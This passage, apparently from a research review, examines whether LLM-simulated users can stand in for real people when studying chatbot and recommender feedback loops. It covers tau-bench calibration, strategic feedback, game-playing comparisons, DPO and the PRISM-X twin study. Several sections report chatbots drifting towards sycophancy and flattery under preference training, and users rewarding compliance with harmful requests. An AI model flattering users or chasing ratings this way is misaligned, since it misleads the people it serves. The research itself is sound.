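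The agent's success also depends on which model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran τ-bench's 115 shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and four models as the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could mistake a nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent, although some of it may be variation between runs.

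The researchers then compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). About 40 people from each group, defined by country, age and, in the United States, dialect, each attempted four of these 18 tasks. The calibration error is:

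ECE = Σᵢ wᵢ | sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulated) |

Here sᵢ is the agent's success rate at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. An error of zero means simulated success matches human success at every level, not just on average.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Agent's success | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
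| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The choice of tasks fixes the average simulated success at 50%. Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of white speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated average, but with only 39.4% of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people over 55, the gap in success between the two groups grew to 19 points and remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences in success between countries were not significant.

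The researchers sorted tasks by how often simulated customers completed them in five attempts, which probably inflates all the calibration errors. If simulated customers complete a task 30% of the time, they still have about a one-in-six chance of failing it five times in a row (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), which would put it at the 0% level. People would then seem to do better than the simulation at that level even if the simulation were perfect. Americans succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks at the 0% level. The sorting can't easily explain the differences between groups, since every group attempted tasks from the same set.

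Because of these group differences, an agent trained on simulated customers learns mainly from the kind of customer they resemble, and the simulation might not show when an update makes things worse for everyone else. Telling the simulated customers to be less polite reduced the error for some of the worst-matched groups, so prompting can correct part of the mismatch.

### What people playing customers can't show

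The human participants were only playing customers, so they could misread what they were supposed to want, such as a flight from New York to Seattle. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Real customers also give wrong order numbers and leave things out, but they don't have to read instructions to know what they want. Some of the apparent difference between people and simulated users may therefore come from the role-play.

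The participants also have nothing at stake. They fill in the survey straight away, whereas a customer whose refund goes to the wrong card may be furious a week later. Every participant has to fill in the survey, so it can't show who would rate without being asked or who would give up halfway.

Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations and removed those it rated poor. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. The screening was meant to remove careless participants, but it may also have removed some ordinary confusion, which would make the human customers seem less confused than real ones.

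τ-bench also says little about the people who matter most in the manipulation experiments. A customer returning an air purifier wants a refund, and flattery is no substitute for one. Someone asking a chatbot whether to leave a partner may want reassurance as much as advice. Accurate ratings from simulated customers would not show that simulated users reward reassurance as often as people do.

### What real ratings respond to

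On real services, ratings depend on who is asking as well as on the answer. Unell and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict, before the medical assistant answered, whether the user would give a thumbs down. Given one question that got a thumbs down and one that got a thumbs up, the model correctly identified which was which about 62% of the time using only the questions. This rose to 72% when the model also used the user's job, the department and which language model would answer.

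They also gave GPT-4.1 the same information and asked it to predict the ratings. It was right 55% of the time, while always predicting a thumbs up would have been right 61%. GPT-4.1 wasn't shown the answers, so this doesn't test how well it would rate them. But it was given the user's job and department and still couldn't predict who would be hard to please, which a simulator has to do when it's given a persona prompt.

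People sometimes reward answers that may be bad for them. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal decisions, for example by having Claude write every message to a romantic partner. Among conversations with feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for this harm were more likely than average to get a thumbs up. This is a correlation among people who chose to rate, so it doesn't show that they gave the thumbs up because of the potentially harmful part of the answer.

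Han and colleagues at Meta found that users seldom give a heart to a chatbot's refusal, even when refusing is right. A safety-trained language model simulating these users might rate the same refusals highly. Training on simulated feedback would then make a chatbot more cautious, while training on real feedback would make it less cautious.

The same team offers the best evidence that a model can predict real ratings. Their reward model, which estimates the chance that a user gives a heart, scored ten versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts. Its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often real users gave hearts when they tried those versions. This is close to an effect match, even though the reward model doesn't role-play a user. However, none of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts. A feedback loop does train versions this way, and they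 may exploit errors in the reward model that these ten never exposed.

### Star ratings in recommenders

Researchers who simulate recommender users often ask them for star ratings. Bougie and Watanabe (2025), for example, tested 1,000 simulated users partly on how accurately they rated items, according to Zhou and colleagues' overview of earlier work. Accuracy alone is a weak test. If half of a film's viewers give it five stars and half give it one, a simulator that always predicts three stars has an average squared error of 4. One that picks five stars or one star with equal probability reproduces the real distribution, but its average squared error is 8. The first simulator looks better, yet neither can teach a recommender which viewers would like the film. A useful simulator has to get the spread of ratings right and also match the high ratings to the viewers who would give them.

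Simulated ratings may have two biases that affect a recommender differently. Positivity bias makes all ratings too high, but the order of the items stays the same if every rating rises equally. Popularity bias changes the order by inflating the ratings of well-known items, perhaps because the simulator's training text contains more praise of them. A recommender trained on these ratings will show popular items more often, so they will collect still more ratings in the next round.

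People mostly rate films they chose to watch, and they chose those films expecting to like them. So if a simulator rates films picked at random, its average rating should be lower than the average in a public data set. If the two averages match, the simulator's ratings are probably too high.

### Follow-up messages as feedback

Few people press a rating button, so AI developers also look for feedback in what users write next. How much they find depends on what they count as feedback. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the sentiment of developers' messages and found a signal in about 8% of turns (around 7% negative and 1% positive), more than 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating. The model agreed with two of the researchers on 75% of a sample of messages they labelled by hand.

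Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, counted much more as feedback. They treated a message as negative feedback if the user rephrased the request, pointed out an error, corrected it or asked for missing information. In 109 conversations that they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. But a user who asks for labels on a chart's axis may be refining a request rather than complaining. When they used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback automatically in full conversations, it found only 36% of it, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback.

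Praise can also be misleading, since some users in these logs praised the chatbot for complying with harmful requests, apparently to encourage it to continue. Liu and colleagues trained two small models on the praise and criticism in these logs, using KTO, the method from the 2024 manipulation experiment. One model improved on most tests, while the other barely changed on short questions and did worse on harder ones.

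The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite criticised replies, with or without the user's complaint. Training on rewrites that used the complaint often helped with short questions, but on the harder test it did worse than training on rewrites made without the complaint. They conclude that feedback in users' messages is noisy and hard to learn from.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute this and blame the language models that judged the results. They repeated the rewriting experiment on 1,000 real conversations. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the user's feedback and 70% without it. The smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53% with feedback and 26% without. For the cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge which version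 was better. It chose the fixed one in 34% of the pairs from Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of those from Qwen.

These figures for real conversations are uncertain because the researchers used another language model to judge whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check. They therefore also tested answers that were correct until they planted errors in them, and here the human check agreed well. Gemini 3.1 Pro again missed many repairs, choosing the corrected answer in 55% of pairs from Gemini 3 Flash and 81% from Qwen.

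In another test, Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of answers by Qwen in which only one answer had the error fixed. It picked the corrected answer 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without help, but 72% of the time when it had needed feedback. So a model tends to be a worse judge on problems it can't solve alone. Real users are most useful for these problems, because they know what they wanted and can try the answer out. In most of the 2024 manipulation experiment, the simulated ratings came from a copy of the model being trained, and that copy would probably share the model's blind spots.

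## Whether simulated users act strategically toward the system

People sometimes skip a song they like because they don't want a week of similar songs. They are behaving strategically, meaning that they choose a response partly for its effect on what the system will do later. A service that trains on the skip treats it as a sign that the listener disliked the song. A simulated user who reacts only to the song would have played it, so a simulator can match people's tastes and still mispredict their feedback.

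### Enjoyment now and recommendations later

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, model a user who responds to T recommendations in a row. Let u(y, r) be the enjoyment a user gets from responding to output y with r. A naive user considers only the current output:

choose r₁ to maximise u(y₁, r₁)

A strategic user adds the enjoyment expected from the later ones:

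choose r₁ to maximise u(y₁, r₁) + E[u(y₂, r₂) + … + u(y_T, r_T) | r₁, A]

Here A is the user's belief about how the system turns responses into recommendations. This belief determines what the user does, even if it is wrong. If T is 1, the two users behave identically.

Suppose a listener would get 5 points of enjoyment from a ballad and none from skipping it. Further ballads would be worth only 2 points each, because they soon grow tiresome, and other songs 4. The listener believes that playing this ballad will make half of the following songs ballads, while skipping it will keep them to one in ten. Each later song is then worth 3 points on average after playing and 3.8 after skipping. With ten songs to come, the totals are:

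- play: 5 + 10 × 3 = 35
- skip: 0 + 10 × 3.8 = 38

The listener skips the ballad. Playing it would be better if six or fewer songs remained. A listener who believed that the service learned only from likes could play the ballad without pressing the like button.

### The music-player experiment

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people to use a music player they had built, and analysed data from 657 after excluding technical failures, inattentive participants and outliers. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose songs at random whatever the listener did, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the recommendations.

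The researchers led half of the participants to expect personalised recommendations at the end (the incentive condition) and the other half to believe the study was about what music people like in general. Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others read that it would give more weight to listening time. A control group read only that they should behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora.

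| Average change per session | Likes and dislikes | Skips within five seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes matter, compared with control | +2.9 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Listening time matters, compared with control | −3.0 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Recommendations promised, compared with none | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |

People who thought that likes mattered gave 11.7 likes and dislikes on average, 80% more than the 6.4 from people who thought that listening time mattered. Those who expected recommendations also spent roughly 18% less time on each song, apparently to get through more songs and give more feedback. Expecting recommendations increased the number of likes and dislikes more among people who often used music services (by 4.7) than among those who rarely did (by 1.5), as the model predicts if frequent users care more about good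 recommendations.

Participants may have been trying to please the researchers. Cen and colleagues reply that people in the listening-time group gave fewer likes although their instructions didn't mention likes, and that the promise of recommendations increased clicks, which nobody had mentioned. But the information about the algorithm had about the same effect on people who didn't expect recommendations, and in the model those people have no reason to react. Habits from real services or a wish to be helpful could explain this. The effect of promising recommendations is therefore better evidence of strategic behavior, although hearing that an algorithm is learning your taste might make you more attentive even if you aren't acting strategically.

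The experiment also counted likes without measuring which songs people enjoyed, so it shows that participants gave more feedback but not whether that feedback was misleading. The evidence of misleading feedback comes from the survey afterwards, which asked whether participants ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. One had given a thumbs up to a Blink-182 song they hated, to hear more punk. Others browsed privately or kept several accounts. ChatGPT, which the researchers used to sort the answers, classed 47% as clearly strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear. The 47% figure is rough because its standard deviation was 19 points over ten attempts and the survey question gave examples of strategic behaviour.

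### When a recommender takes strategic users at face value

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models a service that shows each new user a mixture of content and then shows only one type. The service has exactly the same objective as its users, but its design assumes that people watch whatever they like.

In their main example, a third of the introductory videos are mainstream, a third appeal only to a majority of users, and a third only to a minority. Suppose that minority viewers like 90% of both mainstream and minority videos, and that the later recommendations matter twice as much as the introduction. The service recognises minority viewers if they watch any minority video, or if they watch nothing from the other two categories. People watch few videos in this phase, so a minority viewer who watches whatever they like has a 19% chance of watching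 something mainstream but nothing from the minority category. The service would then mistake them for a member of the majority. On the model's scale, the viewer's total enjoyment is:

- watch everything they like: 0.60 + 0.808 × 1.80 = 2.05
- ignore mainstream videos: 0.30 + 1 × 1.80 = 2.10

Minority viewers therefore ignore mainstream videos they would have enjoyed, and the service estimates that the group dislikes them. Haupt and colleagues also conclude that these viewers will watch minority videos they don't like. That doesn't follow from this example, because avoiding the other categories already identifies the viewers with certainty. However, of the 100 American TikTok users who answered their survey, nearly 60% said they acted to influence their feeds, and some reported watching minority videos they didn't like.

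One proposed remedy is for the service to ignore what people watch in the mainstream category and tell them so. Users could then watch mainstream videos without affecting their recommendations, though the service would have less data to learn from.

Strategic behaviour can also help a recommender. In an example from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), which supplied the model for the music experiment, users avoid clicking on comedy videos they enjoy but which are not typical of their tastes. Both the users and the platform are better off than if the users had clicked.

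### People who train their feeds

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicted that strategic behaviour by users would be fairly limited, if any existed. Later studies suggest that it is common, although most of them rely on self-reports.

For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 mostly young users of Chinese platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin. To change their recommendations, 20 deliberately ignored or swiped past posts, 19 ran searches and 14 clicked on posts. The researchers call this intentional implicit feedback, because users mean these actions as instructions but the platform treats them as by-products of browsing. Twelve people stopped using a platform or switched to another when their feed became repetitive or irrelevant, and one described this as letting the system "cool down". A user who seems to have left can therefore be trying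 to get better recommendations. One participant preferred swiping to pressing "Not interested" because she thought many such presses might keep a post from people who needed it.

Larger surveys found similar behaviour. Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat* reports that 88% of 2,000 regular social media users in Britain and the United States had tried to train their feeds, for instance by lingering on videos or searching for topics they wanted to see. The consultancy MTM ran the survey and used a broad definition of training that includes keeping separate accounts. In Cybersmile's British report *Forced Feed 2026* (2026), half of respondents had acted to change their algorithm after seeing harmful or unwanted content.

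Such efforts may have only a temporary effect. In *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok with accounts they controlled. The feeds responded to signals of disinterest, but when the accounts stopped giving them, the unwanted topic came to dominate many feeds again. More direct controls could reduce the need for indirect signals. In December 2025, for example, Instagram began letting people edit the list of topics behind their video feed (The National, 2026).

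Groups can also coordinate their feedback to promote a musician or content they think a platform suppresses. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models this coordination in a recommender that infers one person's tastes from other people's behaviour. Simulators that generate each user's choices independently leave out both these efforts and malicious campaigns.

One person gains little by strategically exaggerating a thumbs up, because the rating joins a very large training set and may change a later model for everybody. Memory settings and custom instructions, which are standing requests that a chatbot applies to later conversations, benefit the user sooner and more directly. Praise can also bring a direct benefit within a single conversation, as it did for the users in Liu and colleagues' chat logs who praised compliance with harmful requests. Those users wanted help right away, so their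 praise doesn't show how often people rate replies to influence a future model.

### What simulated users know about the system

Most simulated users have no reason to act strategically. *Mirroring Users* (2025) and Yang and colleagues' RecLoop both give the simulated customer its tastes, past choices and current options, but neither tells it how the recommender learns or gives it a stake in later rounds. A customer with a memory can tire of anime and pick something else, but it is reacting to past recommendations, not trying to change future ones.

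Some researchers leave strategy out on purpose. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tests whether assistants learn a user's preferences over many sessions. Its simulated user has no long-term preferences and almost no awareness of how the assistant learns. RecoWorld, a simulator described in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026), comes closer to strategic behaviour because its users signal states such as boredom to guide the recommender. But its designers built this signal in, and it doesn't cover people who hide or exaggerate their tastes.

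*UserLM-R1* (2026) found that existing simulators gave in too easily when an agent refused a request, and trained a new one to reason about its goals before replying. This could make simulated customers better at negotiating a refund, but wouldn't necessarily make them consider what the agent will learn from the conversation.

No published study appears to have directly tested whether LLM-simulated users act strategically toward a system that learns from them. The closest evidence comes from studies comparing how LLMs and people play games.

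### Language models and people in repeated games

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models play rock-paper-scissors against two bots that each followed a fixed rule, and compared the results with those of people in an earlier experiment. The first bot repeated its move after a win and switched after a loss to the move that beats the one it had just played. The second repeated its move after a loss and switched after a win to the move that loses to the one it had just played. People beat the first bot by an average of 2.0 wins and the second by 6.4. The models beat the first bot by 4.5 wins but lost to the second by 6.4.

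A feed is a little like such a bot, because users must infer its rule from how it responds to them. The models adapted to a rule less reliably than people did by this measure, but they included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which much stronger models have since replaced.

Models can also fail to adjust as a game goes on. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used a game where four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Every token put into a shared pot gives each player 0.4 tokens, so the group gains from contributions but each individual does better by keeping their tokens. People's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round as they learned how others behaved, while the Qwen 2.5 models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size.

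The largest Qwen model contributed more in games with no fixed end than in games with one, so it took some account of the future. But announcing the last round made almost no difference, even though contributing then could no longer encourage later cooperation. Teo concludes that the model recognises the type of game but doesn't work out what its position in the game implies.

Other models reason further ahead than people do. In a game called the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone else picks at random, the average is 50 and the best choice is 33. If everyone works that out, the best choice is 22, and further steps lead towards zero. People picked about 37 on average in the original experiment. Teo reports that Alekseenko and colleagues found that leading models picked about 18. Teo's largest Qwen model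 picked 44, so models can reason either less or further ahead than people in the same game.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), an earlier review, found that language models were usually more cooperative than people or closer to the theoretical solution, but did worse in a game that required coordination. It also cites evidence that people pick lower numbers in the beauty contest when they know their opponents are language models. To reproduce this, a simulator would have to represent both how far ahead people think and what they believe about the system they are using.

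### How these errors would distort predicted drift

Simulated users who ignore how their feedback affects later recommendations can make drift look too large or too small. Suppose 1,000 listeners enjoy a ballad, but 400 of them skip it to keep their feeds varied. A recommender with real users records 600 plays, while one with simulated users records 1,000 and narrows the feed faster. If people instead exaggerate their tastes, like the punk fan who gave a thumbs up to a song they hated, the recommender with real users learns a stronger taste, and the simulation understates the narrowing.

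Such users would also fail to reproduce how real users react to a change in the training method. If a service announces that likes now matter more, real users may press the like button more often before the model has changed. Cen and colleagues warn that a platform could mistake extra likes for greater satisfaction when people are actually trying to correct worse recommendations. The response r depends partly on what users believe about the update U, but most simulations leave this out.

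A researcher could tell simulated users how the system updates on their feedback and ask them to care about later rounds, but they might then plan better than real people, who have to guess how the system works. One of Li and colleagues' participants kept seeing merchandise from an anime series after losing interest in it, even after searching for a new series. Simulated users who knew the exact update rule could escape such a feed much sooner, which would make the recommender look less prone to trapping people. In the model by Haupt and colleagues, better planning could instead make simulated feeds separate more than real ones do, because minority viewers who plan perfectly hide all their interest in mainstream videos.

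The simulation could also be inaccurate if its users know when it ends. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which models stopped cooperating in the last round of fixed-length games. Simulated users who know there are fifteen rounds might likewise stop trying to improve their feeds in the fifteenth, whereas real users seldom know which visit will be their last.

For chatbots, strategic ratings could slow the drift towards sycophancy or speed it up. Someone who enjoys a flattering reply might still give it a thumbs down because they want honest advice next time. Someone who wants a permissive chatbot might give a thumbs up to every compliant reply, even the poor ones. A simulator that predicts ratings only from how much the user liked the reply would mispredict both ratings.

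Researchers could measure part of this error by repeating the music experiment with simulated listeners, using written descriptions of the songs. The promise of recommendations would be the most useful condition to copy, because participants were not told which actions the algorithm would learn from. Simulated listeners told that likes matter might press the button more often simply because the prompt mentioned it. The simulation would match the effect seen in people only if the promise produced about 3.6 extra likes and dislikes per session.

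## One experiment run with real people and with their simulated twins

PRISM-X gave 530 people and their simulated twins the same chatbots, topics and ranking task. Two of the four chatbots had been trained on people's preferences, so the study also includes one real step of drift.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains the profiles and chatbot preferences of 1,500 people, collected in late 2023. Of the 530 who came back in September 2025, 32% used language models every day, up from 5% in 2023. What they wanted from an AI had changed much less. After rereading their 2023 descriptions of what they wanted, 92% agreed that these still represented them. The old profiles were therefore a reasonable basis for the twins.

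### The four chatbots

| Chatbot | Extra training | Information about the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | None | None |
| Prompted | None | A written profile in its instructions |
| Pooled | On everyone's 2023 preferences | None |
| Personalised | On the same preferences | Ten learned vectors for each person |

Kirk and colleagues trained the last two from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Unlike KTO, DPO learns from pairs of replies. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presented it as a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning. DPO also doesn't need a separate reward model like the one Meta trained on hearts.

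DPO starts from a goal that older methods share, which is to earn a high reward r without moving far from a reference copy of the model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the model that best meets this goal:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here β controls how closely the model must stay to the reference copy, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives:

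r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The method assumes that a person prefers reply y_w to reply y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in KTO. Both replies answer the same message, so Z(x) cancels and only the model's own probabilities remain:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

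Before training, both ratios are 1, so the model gives the person's choice a probability of 50% and the loss is 0.69. PRISM-X used a β of 0.5, so if training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the other, the predicted probability of the person's choice rises to 67% and the loss falls to 0.41.

The personalised chatbot used a variant called P-DPO, which puts learned vectors in front of the conversation where words would normally go. It computes the loss once with the participant's own vectors and once with generic ones, then combines them:

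loss = α × loss with own vectors + (1 − α) × loss with generic vectors

With α at 0.5, half of the training signal concerned the individual and half concerned people in general.

### What people preferred

Each participant held conversations on four themes: anything they liked, their emotional wellbeing, their values, and something controversial. They wrote an opening message and saw one reply from each chatbot, in random order and without knowing which was which. After choosing a favourite, they had two minutes to continue talking with any of the four chatbots. They then ranked all four and rated each from 0 to 100.

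| Chatbot | Favourite after one reply | Final rating, relative to generic | Average length of first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 characters |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 306 characters |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 characters |

Most of the benefit came from training on people's preferences at all. Fitting the chatbot to the individual added only about 1.5 points.

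GPT-5.4 scored the chatbots' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two trained chatbots scored 0.50 higher than the two untrained ones on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting as a friend rather than a tool) and 0.46 higher on specificity. They also wrote about 300 more characters per conversation. The score differences somewhat overstate the drift from M₀ to M₁, which is the difference from the generic chatbot alone, because the prompted chatbot scored lowest on all three traits and pulled down the untrained average.

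With length and the other traits held constant, ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 points higher for sycophancy and 1.1 points higher for relationship-seeking. Overall, people rated the trained chatbots about 7 points higher than the untrained ones. Multiplying the per-point figures by the differences between the chatbots gives a rough breakdown of that advantage. Extra specificity accounts for about 2.2 points, extra length for 1.9, extra sycophancy for 1.1 and extra relationship-seeking for 0.7. People seem to have preferred the trained chatbots mainly for their fuller, more specific answers, and less for their sycophancy. But the experiment did not randomly assign the traits, so these are associations.

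The sycophancy scores call for some caution. GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same scores when it graded a sample again, which shows that it is consistent, but not that people would agree with it. Its instructions asked about excessive agreement, which depends on whether the user was right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built a grader that first assesses the user's claim, and applied it to three public collections of human preferences. People more often preferred the more agreeable reply, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Some of the agreement that people rewarded in PRISM-X may also have been appropriate.

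The two studies also differ on the effect of a user profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching profile directly before the user's message increased inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points across 14 models. The prompted chatbot in PRISM-X also had a profile, but it was the least sycophantic of the four. This may be because its replies were short, as longer replies tended to score higher on sycophancy.

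### Two kinds of twin

For the simulated half of the study, GPT-4o worked from each participant's 2023 profile and played that person in two ways:

- **The judging twin** read the four conversations that the real participant had held and ranked the chatbots. Everything except the feedback f was human.
- **The chatting twin** received only the theme, held its own conversations with all four chatbots and then ranked them. Here both the responses r and the feedback f were simulated.

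The chatting twin wrote as many messages as the participant had, so the study can't show whether twins and people lose interest in the same chatbots. Neither twin gave ratings from 0 to 100. The comparison of rankings covers 1,855 sets of four conversations, from 497 participants, in which no chatbot failed to answer.

### Agreement about the models

To compare the overall order of the chatbots, Kirk and colleagues used a Plackett–Luce model. It gives each chatbot i a worth wᵢ and treats a ranking as a series of choices:

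P(i comes first) = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)

The same rule then picks second place from the remaining three, and so on. The worths from the human rankings correlated at 0.99 with those from the judging twins and at 0.98 with those from the chatting twins.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each compares only four pairs of numbers. The judging twins reached 0.99 even though they ranked the pooled chatbot above the personalised one, the reverse of the human order. That swap hardly matters, since people's rankings did not clearly separate these top two. In a third version, chatting twins began with the participant's real opening message, and the correlation was 0.95. They ranked the prompted chatbot above the generic one, which is a real error because people clearly preferred the generic one.

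The twins also favoured much the same traits as the real people. The next table shows how the odds of ranking a chatbot first change with one more point of a trait, or with 100 more characters. The twins' figures combine the human estimates with the reported differences between twins and humans.

| Odds multiplied by | People | Judging twins | Chatting twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.32 |
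| Relationship-seeking | 1.12 | 1.08 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 1.33 | 1.46 | 1.32 |
| Length | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.12 |

Kirk and colleagues conclude that people and twins rewarded sycophancy equally. The results for the judging twins fit this conclusion, but for the chatting twins, the paper's appendix gives a multiplier 1.12 times the human one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.23). If this difference is real, training a chatbot on the chatting twins would push it towards sycophancy more strongly than training it on the participants, and would not reward it for acting like a friend.

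Despite its many other faults, the simulation ranked the chatbots in the same order as people did because GPT-4o and people share some preferences. Both like longer replies, so even a crude simulator could have put the trained chatbots ahead of the generic one. Sorting the four chatbots by the length of their first replies reproduces the human order, apart from a tie at the top, and adjusting for length removed about 40% of the trained chatbots' rating advantage. The result is weaker evidence that a simulator can rank chatbots that differ in something on which people and GPT-4o disagree.

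*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) also used both real and simulated participants, to test methods that infer a person's preferred writing style from their edits. The simulated participants exaggerated their preferences, which made those preferences easier to infer. With real people, however, any benefit from the methods was too small to justify the extra computation.

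### Disagreement about individuals

Kendall's tau (τ) measures how closely two rankings agree. Four chatbots form six pairs. If C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders, then:

τ = (C − D) / 6

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for random ones. If a twin swaps a participant's top two chatbots and gets the rest right, five of the six pairs are in the same order, so τ is 0.67. Kirk and colleagues averaged τ over all the rankings and also counted how often the twin picked the participant's favourite.

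| | Average τ | Pairs in the same order | Favourite identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Chatting twins | 0.11 | 56% | 32% |
| Judging twins | 0.22 | 61% | 40% |
| Participants' own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 69% |

The last row measures self-consistency by comparing each participant's ranking with the order implied by the 0–100 ratings they gave the same conversations. This is a demanding benchmark for the chatting twins, because they had talked about different things, and a real person might also change their ranking after four new conversations. Nobody asked participants to repeat a theme, so the fair benchmark is unknown, but it is probably lower than 0.57.

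Random guessing, however, is too easy a baseline. A researcher could ignore the profiles and predict the same order for everybody: personalised, pooled, generic, prompted. The reported odds imply that this would identify a person's favourite about 33% of the time and, if the Plackett–Luce model holds, give an average τ of about 0.21. The chatting twins did no better than this at picking favourites and had a lower τ. The judging twins matched it on τ and beat it on favourites, so they did get some useful information from the conversations or the profiles. For a feedback loop that personalises a chatbot, the chatting twins' rankings would be almost useless as evidence of what a particular person wants.

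Part of the problem was each chatbot's position in the prompt. The order was random, so the chatbot in each position should have won about 25% of the time.

| Ranked best | In first position | In last position |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| Judging twins | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| Chatting twins | 44.9% | 7.2% |

Over many rankings, random ordering stops this bias from favouring any one chatbot, which is another reason the overall ranking of the chatbots held up. In a single ranking, however, a conversation's position can outweigh all the information the twin has about the person. Researchers could reduce the problem by having the twin rank the same conversations several times in different orders and averaging the results.

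### What the twins talked about

Kirk and colleagues grouped opening messages by topic. The groups dominated by twins were about long-running debates, such as remote work and universal basic income. Only real people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to Britain, probably because safety training discourages models from raising such subjects. Only real people discussed the assassination of Charlie Kirk, which happened after GPT-4o's training data ended.

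The twins also resembled one another more than the real people did. The researchers turned each user's messages into a list of numbers and measured the distance between every two users on the same theme. They compared the human and simulated distances using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. D was above 0.90 for every theme, so the human and simulated distances hardly overlapped. The contrast was greatest for emotional wellbeing, the kind of conversation that manipulation experiments tend to use. People's conversations varied most on that theme, while the twins' stayed tightly clustered.

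GPT-5.4 scored the users' messages as well:

| Average score, 1–10 | People | Chatting twins |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy towards the chatbot | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Relationship-seeking | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Disclosing things about themselves | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating their own profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |

Nine in ten human conversations got the lowest possible score for user sycophancy, while the twins routinely flattered the chatbot. Some of the twins' repetition can be explained by the prompt, which told them to reflect their traits and base their responses on their stated preferences. But the prompt also called for short, casual messages, so it doesn't explain their polished style.

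The same chatbots scored 0.41 higher on sycophancy, 0.85 higher on specificity and 1.25 higher on opinionatedness when replying to twins than when replying to people. Replacing people with twins raised measured sycophancy almost as much as the preference training did. A developer who measured one version with people and the next with twins could mistake the effect of switching users for drift.

### Turn by turn

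To see how each party's behaviour followed the other's within a conversation, Kirk and colleagues took the two trained chatbots and the conversations with at least three user messages. GPT-5.4 scored every message. If Uₜ is the user's score in turn t of the conversation and Mₜ now stands for the score of the chatbot's reply to that message, the analysis fits two equations:

Uₜ = a + b Mₜ₋₁ + c Uₜ₋₁ + error

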